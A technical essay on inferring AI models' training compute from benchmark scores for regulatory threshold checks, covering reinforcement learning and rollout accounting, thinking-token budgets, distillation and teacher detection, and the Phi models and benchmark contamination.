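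A model uses compute every time somebody runs it, and this is separate from its training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as one of 100.

### The same base model before and after

The fairest way to measure the gain is to hold the base model fixed. Microsoft's results don't allow this comparison because the company switched to newer base models partway through. Epoch AI gives two better examples.

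| Pair | Test | Before | After | Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1-high | GPQA Diamond | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% |
| GPT-4o and o1-high | MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% | Probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3's base model and R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | 10% | 71% | 3.75% or 20%, depending on the source |

The "high" in "o1-high" means that o1 ran at its highest thinking setting, so the first pair combines the effects of training and of longer answers. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The figure for the extra compute is also Epoch AI's best guess, since OpenAI has not published one.

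Epoch AI's slope on GPQA Diamond is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a rise of 29 points would imply about 260 times the training compute. The rise on MATH Level 5 would imply about 440 times, at 17 points per tenfold increase. Yet 10% more pre-training would have added only about half a point on GPQA Diamond. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites a much lower estimate, that reasoning models perform like non-reasoning models with ten times the training compute. Even a factor of ten is twice the limit used to flag Heron, so on either estimate, comparison with a baseline of non-reasoning models would flag an honestly reported reasoning model.

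R1-Zero is the better documented case because its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published the compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of pre-training. This is consistent with the estimate of 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Epoch AI's later essay puts the share at one fifth without showing the calculation. Converting chip-hours to operations probably wouldn't close the gap, since chips usually run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training.

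DeepSeek trained its better-known R1 in a separate run of 80 hours on 512 chips, or about 41,000 chip-hours, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would buy 147,000 chip-hours, close to the two runs combined.

### How large the share has become

Compute for reinforcement learning has grown quickly since then. Khatri and colleagues cite an increase of more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that compute for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, a stage that used 10% as much compute as pre-training would catch up within about half a year. Growth has to slow after that, because a developer's total chip supply grows much more slowly.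 None of the leading closed developers seems to have published reinforcement learning's share of training compute for a 2026 model, so we don't know whether it now takes up most of the total.

Reinforcement learning still takes a small share of training compute for some models. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for each stage of a model built by continuing the pre-training of an existing one. Reinforcement learning took 763 of about 53,000 hours, or 1.4%, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, took about a third. The list leaves out discarded runs, retries and the text that models generated for translation.

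### What the score still reveals about pre-training

Reasoning training doesn't raise every model to the same level, so it doesn't make compute estimates hopeless. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, testing 36 combinations of the two kinds of training. The loss after pre-training predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

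An inspector could therefore, in principle, fit a baseline to reasoning models alone. Subtracting a fixed "reasoning bonus" from their scores would not work, because models pre-trained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The best split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning also changed with scale. In the best-performing runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the reinforcement learning share rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

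Shen and colleagues also found that, in the larger models, reinforcement learning raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt but hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16. More pre-training could raise the 16-attempt score more than the same amount of reinforcement learning. The 16-attempt score might therefore be a better guide to pre-training compute than the usual single-attempt score, but evidence from small chess models is not enough to rely on it for frontier models.

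Estimating the reinforcement learning compute itself is harder. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how scores rise during this stage, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and fitted

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, nine times C_mid achieves 90% of the gain and 99 times achieves 99%. Near the top, a developer could hide ten elevenths of this compute and the score would barely show it. The ceiling also varies with the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved.

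### More tokens per answer

Ruiloba Portilla studied the effect of longer answers during a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Such a ban would achieve little if a model could make up for a small training run by thinking longer. His analysis does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

He combined scores and token counts from the company Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's training compute figures. The main comparison used GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the models wrote, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose with token count at first and then levelled off.

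When he also grouped the models by training compute, those with more of it scored higher at any token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the test, while those with ten times the compute needed 111,300. By these counts, saving a factor of 10 in training costs a factor of 14 in tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the cost as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.)

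These results are weaker evidence than they look. Different bands contain different models, so a plateau across bands doesn't prove that any one model stops improving. Models trained with more compute are often also newer and use better methods. He also doesn't mention excluding the compute figures that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, and including them would make the finding partly circular.

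His comparison of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids most of these problems. OpenAI released both on the same day, and the larger model took about nine times the training compute. It scored higher at every token budget. But the value of extra tokens depended on the test, so an inspector can't convert thinking tokens into training compute at one fixed rate. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests conversations that involve using tools.

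### Comparing models at equal budgets

If the inspector lets Heron write 14 times as many tokens on GPQA Diamond as the reference models wrote, Heron could perform like a model with ten times its training compute, based on Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of the tradeoff between tokens and training compute. That would explain Heron's entire original compute factor without any hidden compute or distillation.

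The tested model and the reference models need equal thinking budgets. The inspector should record the tokens each model actually writes, because a model with a limit of 100,000 may stop after 5,000. Testing at several budgets is better than testing at one. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models generally keep improving up to larger token counts, so a budget that was large enough for last year's models could limit a new one and hide part of its residual. Compute per token also differs between models. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion, so the larger model uses about 1.4 times as much compute for the same number of tokens.

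Reinforcement learning still has an effect when budgets are equal, so reasoning and non-reasoning models need separate baselines. The reasoning baseline will be less certain for some time, because few developers publish both their pre-training and reinforcement learning compute.

### Whether rollouts count as training compute

Every compute figure in the reasoning baseline, and the declaration under test, should also follow the same rule about rollouts. The usual estimate for reinforcement learning is

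C = 2 × parameters × tokens processed in rollouts + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

If the developer trains once on every rollout token, generation and training together take 8 operations per parameter per token, the figure that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses. Leaving out the rollouts then undercounts the compute by a quarter. But developers often discard most of what the model generates. If only one in 100 attempts at a hard problem succeeds and the developer trains only on that one, generation takes 200 operations per parameter for every 6 used in training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts rejected attempts this way. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained an 8.2-billion-parameter model on multi-step tasks, and rollouts took 89% of the compute.

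Published compute figures follow different counting rules. Shen and colleagues count rollouts, but *Planner-R1* (2025) leaves them out because its software does not report them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from an industry body, does not mention rollouts and advises against counting discarded versions of a model.

The European Commission's guidelines don't name rollouts either, but they suggest that developers should count them. Developers should generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the rule on synthetic data covers discarded samples. Counting rollouts can put a model over the EU threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10^23 on the training steps of reinforcement learning. Without rollouts, the total is 8.4 × 10^24. If rollouts make up 89% of the reinforcement learning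 compute, the full total is 1.16 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. On Heron's invented baseline, that difference corresponds to 1.4 points, which is far too small to detect with a benchmark.

Training compute may also go uncounted when a developer trains several models and merges their skills. Microsoft used reinforcement learning to make three specialist models, fine-tuned a single model on their answers, and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning. The Commission exempts parent models in a distillation, even when parent and student are the same model. Read literally, the exemption would require a developer using this method to count the compute used to generate the specialists' answers for the final model, but not the reinforcement learning that produced the specialists.

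## Distillation from a stronger model

Microsoft used its own specialist models as teachers, but more often the teacher in a distillation is a larger or better-trained model, and it may belong to another company. If it does, the student gets part of its ability from compute that its developer never used, which makes distillation hard to tell apart from hidden compute.

### Copying probabilities and copying text

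In ordinary pre-training, the target for each prediction is the one token that actually came next. After "The capital of Australia is", the target is "Canberra", and all other tokens count as equally wrong. A teacher model can supply a more informative target, because it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 12% and "spoon" almost nothing. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers also learns that "Sydney" is a more reasonable mistake than "spoon". The loss for one prediction is

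loss = −Σ p_teacher × ln(p_student)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Developers can also distil from text alone. The teacher generates answers, often with its reasoning, and the developer trains the student on them as if a person had written them. The target is again a single token at each position, so the benefit comes from the text itself, which can include millions of worked solutions that no person would have had time to write.

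An ordinary commercial interface allows only the text method, because it returns text and sometimes the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position, but not probabilities for the whole vocabulary. To match the full probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's weights or its owner's help. Some companies also hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so customers can train on the final answers but not on the full reasoning traces.

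*Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between these two. Limite is a 1.04-billion-parameter mathematics model from the company Paradigma. Its teacher, the 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker-3B, wrote 5.5 million solutions containing about 26 billion tokens. At each position, Limite learned the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens.

### When a teacher saves compute

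The most careful measurements of what a student gains come from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' full probabilities. The results fit a curve of the form

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

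where N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, so a large enough student with enough training approaches the teacher's loss. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with the student. The curve predicted losses to within about 1%.

The teacher affected the student only through its loss. A small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a large one trained briefly if both had the same loss. Improving the teacher helped up to a point, then made the student worse because it could no longer imitate the teacher well. A developer therefore can't keep increasing the compute factor just by choosing stronger teachers.

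With enough tokens and compute, a model of a given size does at least as well with ordinary training as with distillation, even when the teacher's compute isn't counted. Larger models need more tokens and compute to reach that point.

Whether distillation saves compute at all depends on what one counts. In the simple notation used for training compute, the full cost is

C = 6 × N_student × D_student + 2 × N_teacher × D_student + 6 × N_teacher × D_teacher

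The total compute for distillation includes training the student, running the teacher over the student's training text, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, including or leaving out each of the teacher's two contributions to that total. Distillation could do better when the teacher already existed or would have other uses. When they counted the teacher's training compute toward a single student, distillation always did worse than ordinary training with the same total compute. They consider this unsurprising, since otherwise an indirect way of reducing the loss would work better than reducing it directly.

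Distillation from a stronger model makes the student look unusually efficient only because the student's declaration leaves out the teacher's compute.

The study's curves also suggest how large the anomaly could be. For students with more than about 10 billion parameters and a total compute budget above 10^25 FLOP, the best plan divides compute roughly equally among training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. A developer who followed that plan and declared only the student's training would report about a third of the total, so the compute factor would be at most about 3, well short of Heron's 10. But 10^25 FLOP is hundreds of times the compute of any run in the study, and the plan need not apply to a developer who uses somebody else's teacher, trained with much more compute.

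The experiments also measured loss on web text, not benchmark scores, and did not include reasoning traces. Distillation has much larger effects on tests of reasoning.

### What reasoning traces add

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with ones trained on text generated by DeepSeek's R1. Three of the paper's models show the effect. The compute column here includes the base model's pre-training.

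| Model | Training compute | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 30.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after distillation from R1 | 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 49% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 46.7% | 22.5% |

The distilled model beat one with nearly nine times its training compute on both tests. Running a line through the two ordinary models gives a rough baseline, on which GPQA Diamond scores rise by 17.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The distilled model scores 18.6 points more than the ordinary model of the same size, so

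compute factor = 10^(18.6 ÷ 17.3) ≈ 12

Measuring scores in log-odds, corrected for guessing, instead of percentage points gives a factor of about 11. On AIME 2024, where guessing hardly helps, the factor is about 1,100 in percentage points and about 150 in log-odds.

Two models are too few for a reliable baseline. The distilled model also writes out long reasoning before it answers, unlike the ordinary Llamas, so a baseline of reasoning models with equal token budgets would produce a smaller factor. Even so, an inspector using a baseline of ordinary models would flag the distilled model on either test, although its developers had hidden nothing.

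Wani and colleagues make a much bigger claim, that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is over 2,000 times as compute-efficient as training an ordinary one. They reach this number by comparing the distillation alone with the whole pre-training of a similar model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. But the student started from Qwen3-8B and would have been useless without that pre-training. They did show that distillation greatly improved a finished model for well under 1% more compute.

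Their estimate of the compute used for distillation is also uncertain. They multiply by all 685 billion of R1's parameters, though R1 uses only about 37 billion for each token, which overstates the compute needed to generate the teacher's output by a factor of about 18. Their assumption of 750 tokens per sample lowers the estimate too much, since the solutions that Limite learned from averaged about 4,700. With both numbers corrected, the distillation would still take less than 0.1% of the compute used to pre-train Llama 3.1 8B.

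### Distillation and reinforcement learning on one small model

Limite's training record shows how much of a small reasoning model's score can come from a teacher. Before distillation, the base model solved 17% of AIME 2026 problems when prompted to reason. After distillation, which used about 11% as many tokens as pre-training, the model solved 82%. Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other later stages raised the score to 94%.

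The later stages started from a much better model, so this isn't a clean comparison between distillation and reinforcement learning. The base model was also limited to 8,192 tokens per answer, compared with 61,440 after distillation, so part of the improvement comes from longer answers.

However, a teacher could plausibly help a weak model more. A small base model fails many hard problems on every attempt, so reinforcement learning can't use them. A teacher's solution gives the student a target at each token, even on problems it would never have solved alone. Prignano and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning in their setup mostly strengthened behaviour the model already had. When progress stalled, they added solutions from larger models to teach the model what it lacked.

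The finished student scored 94.0% on AIME 2026, compared with 93.9% for VibeThinker-3B, and beat it by wider margins on four of the other six mathematics tests. An inspector therefore can't rule out a suspected teacher just because the student outperforms it.

### One student counted three ways

Limite's developers say it matches models trained with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute. Their figure of 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP covers pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning or any compute used by a teacher model.

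Generating the 26 billion tokens took about 2 × 3 billion × 26 billion, or 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute used to train VibeThinker-3B itself is harder to estimate. If we assume its developers trained it on 10 trillion tokens, training took 6 × 3 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| What the count includes | Total | Relative to the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 |
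| The student's training and the teacher's solutions | 1.87 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.09 |
| Both, and 1% of the teacher's training | 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.1 |
| Both, and all of the teacher's training | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 106 |

In this case, generating the solutions adds little to the total compute, but counting the teacher's training can increase it a hundredfold. If all of that training is counted, most of Limite's apparent efficiency could disappear.

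Nobody has a good rule for choosing what share of a teacher's training compute to attribute to a student. VibeThinker-3B is a model in its own right, so attributing all of its training compute to one student would be odd. Dividing that compute by the number of students would be fairer, but the number is unknown and can grow after the developer files its declaration. The teacher may also have had teachers, whose training compute would raise the same question.

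Even the row with the teacher's solutions is incomplete. It leaves out solutions that the developers generated but discarded because their answers were wrong. The fine-tuning also used solutions from two newer Qwen models, and an earlier stage trained Limite to prefer answers from Qwen3-32B over those of a much smaller model. At least a third of the pre-training text was also written by models, including rewritten web pages and synthetic textbooks.

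### What the EU would have a developer count

When a teacher supplies probabilities for the student to match, Erben and colleagues would count the compute for running the teacher, but not for training it. When the teacher supplies text, they would count neither.

Their reason is that a developer can reuse the text for other models, as with text written by people. They also point out that auditors can't easily tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. The compute used to produce a sample also depends on how many others the developer threw away, which could be nine or ninety-nine. But they acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count.

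The distinction isn't entirely clear, because a developer can also store and reuse a teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues include the case where one set of stored probabilities is used to train many students. By the reuse argument, the compute used to produce those probabilities shouldn't count either.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, by contrast, developers must count the compute used to generate text, including discarded samples, unless the data is public. Both the study and the guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Limite is far too small for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but if they applied and the solutions were private, its developer would have to count the compute in the table's second row, plus the compute for the discarded solutions and the reinforcement learning.

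The discarded samples could determine whether a larger model gets flagged. Suppose Heron performs as if it had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer declared 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which covers only Heron's own training. Suppose also that part of its training text came from a teacher that uses 500 billion parameters per token, and that the developer kept a trillion of the teacher's tokens.

| Share of the teacher's text that the developer kept | Compute for generating it | Corrected declaration | Heron's compute factor |
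|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.5 |
| One token in four | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.3 |
| One token in eight | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 |

With a limit of 5, Heron is still flagged if the developer used all of the teacher's output, but not if the developer kept only a quarter of it. If the developer kept only an eighth, Heron is above the EU threshold, even though its own training is unchanged.

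A developer that buys text from another company may be unable to do this calculation, because it knows how many tokens it paid for but usually not how many parameters the teacher uses. Erben and colleagues note a similar difficulty in measuring compute on hardware that the developer can't access. An honest developer might therefore have to guess, and an inspector would struggle to prove that a low guess was dishonest.

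### Detecting a teacher

If an inspector could show that a model learned from a particular teacher, they would have less need to explain its score by hidden compute. Asking the model who made it is unreliable, because developers can train it to give a different name. Comparing writing styles can also mislead, since models trained on similar text resemble each other even without distillation. Two research groups published more elaborate tests in October 2025.

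In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) assume that the inspector has the student's weights and can query several possible teachers. For image classifiers, their program creates artificial images that the student classifies with confidence, gives them to every candidate teacher, and picks the teacher whose outputs are most like the student's.

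The experiments covered image classifiers and models that generate images from text, but not language models. Accuracy improved over the best existing method by 59.6% on CIFAR-10 and 71.2% on ImageNet, two standard image collections, and by 20% on image generation. The method for classifiers relies on the teacher's scores for every category, which is much more than a chatbot's interface reveals about its next token.

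In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) study language models. Their method uses the way mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. They measure how often each expert handles code, mathematics and other subjects, and which experts tend to work together. They hypothesize that a student inherits some of these patterns from its teacher.

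Outsiders can't see the internal routing of most commercial models, and many of these models have no experts. Li and colleagues therefore train a stand-in called Shadow-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that learns to imitate the text of the model under investigation. The inspector trains one stand-in for the suspected teacher and another for the student, then compares their routing.

They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, relying only on its text output. For each of nine datasets covering programming, mathematics, science and riddles, they trained one small student with distillation and one without, and the detector had to identify the distilled one. They report up to 94% accuracy when the detector had access to the students' internals, and 100% when it used stand-ins for both teacher and student.

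A perfect score on nine pairs is encouraging but imprecise, since a detector with 72% accuracy would still get all nine right about one time in twenty. The task was also easier than a real investigation, because each pair contained one distilled model. An inspector has a single suspicious model and no undistilled counterpart to compare it with, so they would need to know how often the detector wrongly flags undistilled models.

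Neither method can find a teacher the inspector hasn't thought of. The version by Shi and colleagues that chooses among candidates always picks one, even if the real teacher isn't on the list. A threshold on the similarity score could allow the answer "none of these", but somebody would have to calibrate it on models with a known training history.

Further training is another obstacle. The perfect score for Shadow-MoE came from student models tested right after distillation or ordinary training. Limite, by contrast, went through three rounds of reinforcement learning after distillation, along with fine-tuning on text from other models. Its developers also averaged the weights of several versions. Any of this could weaken the traces of the original teacher, and the results from the nine pairs don't show how much would remain.

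### What a positive result means for hidden compute

If a detector correctly identifies Heron's teacher, the inspector has an explanation for the high score that is consistent with an honest declaration, because the EU's rules don't count the teacher's training. The result doesn't show how many tokens the teacher generated or how much they improved Heron. It also doesn't rule out hidden compute, because a developer can both distil from a stronger model and underreport its own training.

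A positive result from the detector is most useful as a reason to ask for records. If the declaration includes nothing for synthetic data, the inspector can ask how much text the teacher generated, how much of it the developer discarded, and whether the data is public. The answers could show that the declaration is false, which the detector alone can't do.

A negative result is weak evidence against distillation, because the real teacher may not have been among the candidates or later training may have erased the signs. Distillation is hardest to detect when a company trains a very large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller one. The large model's training may be the main reason for the small one's score, but outsiders can't query the large model, so neither detector could identify it.

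## Curated data, the Phi models and training for the test

Microsoft has named the teacher models behind its small Phi models and described much of their training data, which few developers do. The Phi models are well-known outliers and largely account for Microsoft's compute factor of about 60 in the MIT data. An inspector would usually have to investigate to learn what Microsoft has disclosed, but even with this information, researchers disagree about why the models score so high.

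### From phi-1 to Phi-4

The first Phi model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes short Python programs. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that most public code teaches a model little, because much of it only sets constants or depends on files the reader can't see. They had GPT-4 grade the educational value of about 100,000 code samples, trained a small classifier on the grades, and used it to filter 35 billion tokens of code down to 6 billion. They also had GPT-3.5 write just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

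The model trained on the filtered code and the textbooks for about eight passes, or 51 billion tokens in all. It then solved 29% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A short round of training on the exercises, which GPT-3.5 had written, raised this to 50.6%, a little above GPT-3.5's own score of 47%.

Tests on a smaller model with 350 million parameters show how much each kind of data helped.

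| Training data | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered code, about 200 billion tokens | 12.2% |
| Filtered code, about 75 billion tokens | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and textbooks | 20.1% |
| Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% |

The score on unfiltered code had stopped rising, so more training on the same code would not have closed the gap for a model of this size. Filtering clearly improved the data, although it relied on GPT-4's judgement. But the largest gain came from the exercises, which a stronger model wrote in the same format as the test.

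*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the method to common sense and general reasoning. The new model, phi-1.5, was no larger than phi-1 but did about as well as Llama 2 7B on nearly all the benchmarks. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, phi-1.5, which used no web text, solved 40% by writing programs, while a version trained only on filtered web text solved fewer than 3%.

Later models were larger, with 2.7 billion parameters in Phi-2, 3.8 billion in Phi-3-mini and 14 billion in Phi-4, according to *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025). In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe training Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, most of them synthetic, with GPT-4o as the teacher. They generated about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text, so the model must have seen much of it many times.

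To make this text, they took passages from web pages, books and code and had a model turn them into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. A model then criticised and revised the drafts. For questions without a reliable solution, they generated several answers and kept the most common one. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and also dropped those whose answers were completely inconsistent.

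Phi-4 scores 56% on GPQA and the largest phi-3 model scores 31%, though they have the same number of parameters and nearly the same design. At Epoch AI's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 25-point gain would take about 120 times the compute. Much of the improvement seems to come from the later training stages. Phi-4 led phi-3 on the MATH competition problems by about 9 points after pre-training alone and by 36 points once both models were finished, though the two comparisons used different test formats.

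Microsoft released reasoning versions of Phi-4 in April 2025. It trained them on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, so they should be compared with other reasoning models.

### Compute at equal scores

The table compares the training compute of two Phi models, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, with that of ordinary models that have almost the same scores.

| Phi model | Training compute | Ordinary model with the same score | Its training compute | Ratio |
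|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 before the exercises (29% on HumanEval) | 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP | CodeGen-Mono-16.1B (29%) | 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 140 |
| Phi-4 (70% on MMLU-Pro, 80% on MATH) | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | Qwen 2.5 72B (70% and 80%) | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 |

CodeGen is 15 months older than phi-1. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the age gap explains a factor of about 4 and leaves a factor of 35 unexplained. Qwen 2.5 came out only a few months before Phi-4, so this trend explains little of the second ratio, which is well above the limit of 5 used for Heron.

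Whether Phi-4 looks anomalous depends heavily on the test. On IFEval, which measures instruction following, it scored 63%, compared with 85% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 79% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, so an inspector who used only IFEval would find nothing suspicious. Phi-4 is also weak at recalling facts.

Phi-4's reported hardware use fits its published size and token count. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports 21 days of training on 1,920 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 970,000 chip-hours. If each chip peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second, the published size and token count imply that the chips ran at 24% of peak speed, within the usual range of 20 to 60%. At 60%, the same chip-hours could have supplied 2.5 times as much compute.

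Counting the teacher models' compute reduces both ratios. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. At that size, generating a billion tokens of textbooks would have taken 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, almost as much as training phi-1, and including it cuts phi-1's ratio from 140 to about 75. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. If it uses 200 billion parameters per token, the 400 billion synthetic tokens took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which lowers Phi-4's ratio only to 8. If Microsoft kept one generated token in five, the ratio falls to 4.8 and Phi-4 is no longer flagged.

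The Phi models owe their scores to both better data and distillation. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier Phi models "largely distill" GPT-4. They argue that Phi-4 goes beyond distillation because it beats GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH, but the distilled model Limite also beat its teacher. A better argument is that the most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer, so Phi-4's training text could be more accurate than GPT-4o's usual output. Abdin and colleagues also found that questions written by people worked substantially better than synthetic ones. The published results don't show how much of the scores comes from better data and how much from distillation.

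### Leaked questions and fresh tests

From the start, sceptics suspected that the Phi models had been trained on the test questions or close copies of them. GPT-3.5 generated phi-1's training exercises, which could have included paraphrased HumanEval problems.

Gunasekar and colleagues looked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the exercises and the test. They found four matches, all false alarms. They then compared the meaning and structure of the programs, removed the exercises that resembled a test problem, and retrained the model. The largest cut removed 354,000 of about 880,000 exercises.

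After that cut, the retrained phi-1 still solved 45.1% of HumanEval, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters. The difference is only six problems out of 164, though Gunasekar and colleagues call it a large margin. On the 48 problems that had resembled none of the original exercises, phi-1 scored lower than StarCoder, 27% to 31%. But StarCoder used more than 200 times as much compute, so phi-1 would be an extreme outlier even if the two models had scored the same.

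A separate team at Microsoft also wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers. Phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrank from 17 points to 1 on these problems. But before it was trained on the exercises, phi-1 scored 37%, close to CodeGen-Mono-16.1B's 38%, so the comparison behind the ratio of 140 held up on new questions.

Outsiders ran a larger test on later models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, all written by people without help from language models, and called the set GSM1k. To check that the sets matched, other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so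 harder questions don't explain a model's lower score on GSM1k.

Some models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems. The largest drop reported in the first version of the study was 13 points. Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size and release, while the leading models showed little difference. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of the GSM8K questions, a sign that these models had partly memorised the questions.

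Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Using the slope of 0.789, a 6-point drop from a score near 50% is equivalent to roughly halving the compute, although that slope comes from a different test. Overfitting to GSM8K therefore explains a small part of Phi-2's advantage.

For Phi-4, Microsoft improved how it removed test questions from the training data. It also tested the model on the November 2024 AMC, an American mathematics contest held after the training data was collected. The researchers ran this test only after finalizing all their training settings. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, including closed ones.

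This is good evidence that Phi-4 had not memorised its answers to MATH. It doesn't show that the model is equally strong elsewhere, because Microsoft had also collected tens of millions of problems with solutions. It did so partly because such data had raised earlier models' scores on academic tests. Someone who practises thousands of contest problems will do well in a new contest without having seen the questions.

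### Practising the task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this kind of practice "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about a test during training, such as adding question-and-answer text to the pre-training data or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves.

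They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log(C) − c) + θ × (1 if the model is newer, otherwise 0)

where C is pre-training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise. The coefficient θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

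Next they fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The difference between newer and older models fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant.

Other experiments point to the same cause. Fine-tuning only the older models raised their scores by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Question format also mattered. On ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), a model's answer is usually the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both benchmarks as multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

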